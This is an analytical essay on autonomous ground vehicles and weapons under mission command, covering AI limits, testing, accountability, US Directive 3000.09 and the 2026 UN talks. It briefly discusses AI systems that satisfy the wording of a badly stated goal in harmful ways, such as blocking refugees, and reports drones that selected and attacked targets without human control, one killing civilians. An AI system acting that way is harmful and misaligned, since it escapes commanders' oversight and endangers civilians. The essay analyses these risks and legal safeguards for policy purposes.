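In a harder version of the story, the commander's wishes would conflict. The soldier would start bleeding again while the link was down. The open route would save ten minutes and perhaps the soldier's life, but it could lead enemy drones back to the unit. The commander put concealment above speed when the soldier was stable, but might not do so now. A good medic might choose the wrong route, but would at least recognise that the commander's priorities might have changed. This problem doesn't arise in the published story because the casualty stays stable.

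In this scenario, the vehicle succeeds because its inventors wrote that it did. The story illustrates their proposal well, but it is not evidence that a machine could carry it out. Using it to raise Bunker's ratings comes close to assuming the conclusion.

### Which limits better AI could remove

Machines fall short of mission command for at least four reasons, which better models would affect very differently.

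Better models help most with understanding context. A current language model can infer that a hospital needs ambulances to cross a bridge, even if nobody has written this into the order, but it may lack the information that this unit always leaves one lane clear. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, argue that a soldier could state an intent to an autonomous swarm if the algorithm shared the soldier's reference points. They want the Army to collect those reference points as data from exercises and wargames, much as officers have long learned from map exercises and studies of old battles.

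Some of the context will still be missing, because no model can infer a fact that has reached neither its sensors nor its memory. If friendly vehicles arrive an hour early while the link is down, a machine at the bridge may fail to anticipate them, however capable its model is. A human lieutenant without a radio has the same problem. Better sensors or links would help more here than a better model.

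Specifying the goal is difficult because a machine can achieve it in ways the commander doesn't want. It can keep the enemy from using a bridge by destroying it, or by blocking everyone who approaches, including refugees. A more capable model is more likely to infer that the commander wants neither, and it can also request clarification. But the commander may not have decided how long refugees can be delayed to protect a hospital, and the model can't infer a preference that doesn't exist. If the link is down, the machine has to make that decision without the commander.

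A strong planner can also find more ways to satisfy the wording of a badly stated goal. People do this too. The German generals stretched an order to destroy the enemy to cover whatever they wanted to do. With a machine, the cause may be harder to see. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers think it has become attached to the sergeant, but a quirk of its training has given too much weight to familiar data. This is harmless on a supply run, but a similar quirk in an armed vehicle might go unnoticed until it did harm.

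Testing may become harder as machines improve. An explicit order to drive to a point and watch a bridge has a limited number of outcomes, and engineers can check most of them. The mission-type order leaves the nine decisions in the table to the machine. If each had only three reasonable answers, there would be $3^9$, or 19,683, combinations, before allowing for weather, terrain or enemy action.

Engineers don't need to try every combination, but they do need many trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that a machine fails less often than some rate $q$, they need about

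$$n\approx\frac{3}{q}$$

trials in a row without a failure. A limit of one failure in 100 missions requires about 300 trials, and one in 1,000 requires about 3,000. If each trial lasts four hours, 3,000 of them take 500 days of continuous testing. A model that fails ten times less often therefore needs ten times as many trials to prove it. A significant change to the software could make it necessary to start again.

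Simulation makes trials much cheaper, and better AI could help invent difficult cases. But simulated enemies do only what their designers anticipate or their software can generate, and a real enemy will look for whatever the tests missed. Hepworth and colleagues accept that engineers may not be able to predict what such a machine will do in every situation. They would instead use constraints to shape its choices and have commanders train with it.

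Commanders give junior leaders mission orders in training, where mistakes do little harm, and delegate more as they see good judgement. They do this without testing any lieutenant in 3,000 battles. An army could give machines more freedom in the same gradual way. The comparison is imperfect, because every vehicle with the same software may share a fault and show it at the same time, whereas a lieutenant's blind spot is particular to that person.

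Better AI doesn't remove the problem of accountability. Armies can question, demote or imprison a lieutenant who abuses a mission-type order, and lieutenants know this when they make decisions. The prospect of punishment has no such effect on a vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank to show what they are fit to do, but this would certify a robot's abilities without making it accountable.

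Hepworth and colleagues are right that human decisions always lie behind a machine's deployment, and under US doctrine the commander would remain responsible anyway. But replacing a human subordinate with a machine removes someone who would share the blame and could refuse to act. German soldiers, for example, have a legal duty to disobey an order that would result in a crime. A commander who alone must answer for a machine's choices has a strong reason to leave it few choices, however capable it is. This incentive would exist under almost any law on responsibility.

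### The evidence from 2026

The most relevant military experiment of 2026 involved planning, and people stayed between the plan and the action. Project Convergence, the US Army's largest experiment, held at Fort Irwin from 17 to 29 July, included COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory's planning software. COA-GPT generates possible courses of action for a staff to compare and is meant to cut planning from hours or days to seconds.

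According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, programme manager Amar Marathe called communicating intent clearly to machines across a distributed team a major scientific hurdle. The laboratory's approach includes letting leaders draw on a shared map. This is probably a good idea, but it makes the intent more explicit, so it doesn't show that software can work from less explicit orders.

The Army published no measurements from the experiment, such as how often officers accepted the plans or how much they had to correct. Even excellent results would not show that a machine could handle mission command. A staff officer can discard a poor plan from the software, but a vehicle behind enemy lines may carry out a poor plan of its own. The software also works before the battle, while much of what a subordinate must do under mission command comes later, when the plan fails.

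A brigade commander found in 2026 that language models planned poorly in three-dimensional terrain. This would matter at the bridge, where a good plan depends on what a vehicle can see from each bank and whether a slope hides the ford. However, this is one officer's experience, and it may not apply to the newest models because they change so quickly. Route-planning software that uses a terrain model could also handle part of the problem.

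Industry is more optimistic. David Roberts, the head of a company that sells robots, forecasts that they will be able to follow mission-level orders within one to two years. He has a commercial interest, but the forecast is plausible for goals such as watching a road or delivering supplies, which software can already break into steps. Mission command, however, also requires the subordinate to recognise when a goal no longer makes sense.

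An army could test this directly by giving a vehicle and a group of junior leaders the same 100 missions, each with a stated purpose and a link that fails halfway. In 50 of them the original plan would still serve the purpose, and in the other 50 something would have changed, such as the hospital leaving early or the enemy finding the ford. Experienced officers who knew the full situation would judge each decision. The army would need to count unnecessary departures from the plan separately from missed ones, since a machine that abandoned every plan would be right in all 50 changed missions and wrong in all the others. Neither Hepworth and colleagues nor the Army's account of COA-GPT reports such a trial.

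## Law and policy on who may order fire

A commander who gives a machine more autonomy keeps the legal duties that come with an attack. No treaty says that a person must approve each shot, but the law of armed conflict requires someone to make certain judgements before a weapon fires. This law already applies to autonomous weapons, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, although countries have not agreed on special rules for them.

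### What the law asks of an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, and treating a person as a civilian when in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are practical steps that reduce harm, such as checking the target, choosing a suitable weapon and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

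Planners can do part of this work hours ahead, and the rest falls to whoever orders fire:

| Duty | What planners can settle earlier | What is left for the order to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Which vehicles the enemy uses, and where civilians live | Whether this object is an enemy vehicle, and whether its crew is surrendering |
| Proportionality | How much the type of target matters to the operation | Whether destroying this one is worth the harm to people nearby now |
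| Precautions | The weapon, the time of day and any warning to civilians | Whether to look again, wait or call off the attack |

Proportionality depends on the purpose of the operation. Destroying an enemy armoured car beside an occupied farmhouse could justify some risk to the house if the car is about to cut off a field hospital, but would achieve very little if its crew has abandoned it with a broken engine. The two situations could look identical on the operator's screen. A fire command can leave out the commander's reason, but the person giving the command has to know that reason to judge whether the shot is lawful.

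The treaty places most of these duties on people who "plan or decide upon an attack", and lawyers disagree about how much a single attack can include, which affects orders approved in advance. If an hour's permission to fire along a stretch of road counts as one attack, the commander can make the judgement before the hour begins, but if each shot is a separate attack, somebody has to judge each one. Even if the whole hour counts as one attack, a commander who can't contact the vehicle can't call off the attack when civilians arrive.

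### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no method, and states need not publish the results. Britain, Germany, Ukraine, Russia and China are all parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews.

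A lawful weapon can still be used unlawfully, so a weapons review does not determine whether a particular attack is legal. If software chooses the targets, the review also has to consider where the army will use it. Software that can tell tanks from tractors on open farmland may fail in a town. Reviewers could approve it for farmland only, but that limit would protect people in a town only if it also appeared in the vehicle's orders.

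Software updates also complicate reviews, because a review covers only the version examined. Some systems could even keep learning after deployment. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that certification may then become uncertain, because the weapon encounters conditions that nobody tested and an enemy can feed it misleading data.

The Pentagon wants faster legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. Under its memorandum of 28 September 2026, these reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That may be enough time to review a familiar gun on a new mount, but it is short for software that picks its own targets.

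### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy on autonomy in weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and replaced in 2023. It covers weapons, so an unarmed supply or scouting vehicle falls outside it however well it drives itself. The classes depend on who selects the target:

| Class | Definition | Example on a ground vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | Software finds and tracks a tank, and the operator selects it for attack |
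| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | A vehicle fires on any armoured vehicle it finds along a road |
| Operator-supervised autonomous (part of the autonomous class) | Selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable | A turret shoots at incoming drones while an operator watches |

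A vehicle with fire-order-only autonomy is semi-autonomous, but the semi-autonomous class also allows looser human control. The operator can select a whole group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so one decision may cover many shots, and the software may choose when to fire. A model of tank does not count as a group, so permission to fire on every tank of one model would make the weapon autonomous.

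US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every shot. For some weapons, a commander could exercise that judgement when deciding where and for how long to use them. The directive also sets out how a weapon that needs no approval for individual targets can enter service.

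The phrase has remained in use since 2012, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls it a centrepiece of the US position in UN talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving it ambiguous. Official statements probably add to the confusion. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV, but the directive permits more than this stated practice.

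Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the second review, tests must have shown how the weapon performs under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

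A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes normally needs the full review, so an army could not avoid it by promising to keep the autonomous mode switched off. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive weapons are exempt from senior review. One exemption particularly relevant to unmanned ground vehicles covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a deployed uncrewed vehicle, provided that they select only "materiel targets", such as incoming drones. The directive does not specify whether a vehicle with a crew inside counts as materiel. It also classifies weapons by their design, so a turret would apparently still count as "operator-supervised" after its link failed and nobody could supervise it.

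The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

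### Changes to US policy in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 text was still the latest version in June 2026, when President Trump ordered an update, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a yearly review. The order's 90-day deadline for the update passed on 3 September. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it.

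CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new version should cover more than the vehicle or drone that delivers the force. It would also count the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. At Fort Knox, a warning drawn from satellite images started the search before any vehicle moved. A review of the vehicle alone would miss errors made at that stage.

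The military's targeting doctrine has moved towards less human involvement. The version approved in April 2026 says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It forecasts what commanders may need but does not authorise any vehicle to fire.

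Congress may put some of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would keep the phrase about human judgement and specify what it requires. Weapons would have to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. Operators cannot supervise, intervene in or manually control a vehicle that has lost its link, so the final wording could decide whether an autonomous weapon may keep firing after contact ends. Congress had not passed the bill by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

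In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts. The sample was small, and not all of the projects were weapons. The guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09, so the survey doesn't show that anyone violated the directive.

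### What other countries say and do

Britain's published policy is close to the American one. Its 2022 statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean watching the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so Britain, like the United States, does not promise human approval of every shot. The policy may be loosening. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* briefly mentions a Financial Times report that Britain may let AI choose targets in war. In Kenya, the British Army's ground robots searched for targets and reported them.

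At the UN talks in 2022, Germany, France and five other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons. Under this proposal too, a commander could keep control without approving each target. The German trial of robots with an infantry platoon was more cautious, since a robot could request a person's permission before certain tasks, but it was a research exercise.

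China's 2022 paper for the talks divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without any human intervention throughout its task, can't be stopped, strikes indiscriminately and evolves by itself. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a ban would cover almost no weapons, because an off switch would be enough to exempt one. China has not fought a major war for decades, so there is little evidence of what its forces would do in combat.

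In its papers for the talks, Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In November 2026, Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to LB.ua, which cites The Guardian.

Russia and Ukraine differ less in practice than in their diplomacy. Both mostly drive their ground robots remotely, and both have reportedly let flying drones choose targets. Homeland Security News Wire reports a case from each side. A Ukrainian drone developer said that 10 drones lost their communications link, then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers, though a developer has an interest in making such a claim. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian commanders concluded that it had guided itself because it had cameras and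 an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but it doesn't show whether the software chose the victims or flew to a place that someone had set before launch.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners originally made "meaningful human control" their central demand. The phrase suggests that a person must be able to direct or stop the weapon, but governments never agreed on what makes control meaningful. The United States preferred "judgment", which a commander can exercise before the weapon starts searching for targets.

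The convention's group of government experts switched to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its working drafts. The phrase includes both sides' preferred nouns, and "context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary with the situation. A turret defending an empty field against drones might need only a person who can switch it off, while a vehicle searching a town might need an order for every shot. This compromise makes agreement easier but shifts the dispute to who decides what each context requires. If armies decide for themselves, one under pressure could set a lenient requirement.

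Before the convention's review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026, the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

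Early on 21 November, the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which keeps a binding protocol possible. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people.

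In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. The Assembly doesn't need consensus, so supporters could try to negotiate a treaty there or on their own. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the states whose armies matter most could stay out.

### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had reached an understanding in Shenzhen. He said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with "SI", the Trump administration's term for AI, and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He also gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve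 humans, Bessent says*.

If humans must take part in every military decision, they may have to approve each target an armed ground vehicle fires on. A rule that covers only the launch of a major operation could let a general order an offensive and leave a thousand vehicles to choose their own targets, since one vehicle firing on a patrol would hardly count as a major operation.

Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. In its account of the talks, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now it is a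 political signal, with no published requirements for operators to consult.

### Who answers for a wrong shot

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody may be answerable when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. In his view, the programmers could not predict the weapon's choice, the commander did not make it, and punishing a machine is pointless. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths. The argument is stronger for weapons that continue to learn after deployment.

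Armies usually reply that a chain of command always exists, and that someone in it decided to send the weapon knowing it might make mistakes. NDTV reports that the revised US targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. The state is also responsible under international law for what its forces do, and may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

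Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by responsibility. An army can always name an officer who is officially responsible, but whether that officer deserves blame or has committed a crime is harder to settle and depends largely on the order.

Autonomy adds little to the problem of assigning blame when an operator orders a vehicle to fire on one identified object. Suppose the object turns out to be a tractor with a farmer aboard. An investigator can look at the image the operator saw and ask whether a careful person would have fired. If the tractor was obvious, the operator is to blame, although a commander who gave one person too many alerts to check may share the blame. If the image was misleading, the operator made an honest mistake and might go unpunished, as a human gunner might for the same mistake.

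Suppose a commander tells an armed vehicle to keep the enemy from using a bridge until noon and lets it choose its own targets, and it fires on a bus full of refugees. If a lieutenant had given the order to shoot, an investigator could ask why. Here the only human decision to examine is the commander's, and the commander never considered a bus. The law holds commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented, but software can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal, which usually requires proving intent or at least that the commander knowingly took a serious risk. Sparrow's argument is much stronger in this case. Supporters of "meaningful human command" would still hold the commander responsible for the mission, but that doesn't establish guilt for the deaths on the bus.

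The commander can't always plead surprise, however. If tests show that the software picks a wrong target once in 100 engagements, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target in 200 engagements is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

Nobody could have predicted that this particular bus would be hit, but a commander who planned 200 engagements should have expected to hit something like it. It is reasonable to blame the commander for accepting that error rate near a road full of refugees. But the law applies to particular attacks and has no clear offence of accepting too high an error rate across many of them.

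An army that wants to give machines open orders and still hold someone accountable could require a named commander to sign for the expected error rate before each mission, with the test results attached. If the target-selection records in the Senate's draft survived the battle, an investigator could then use them to check whether the vehicle had behaved as the tests predicted.
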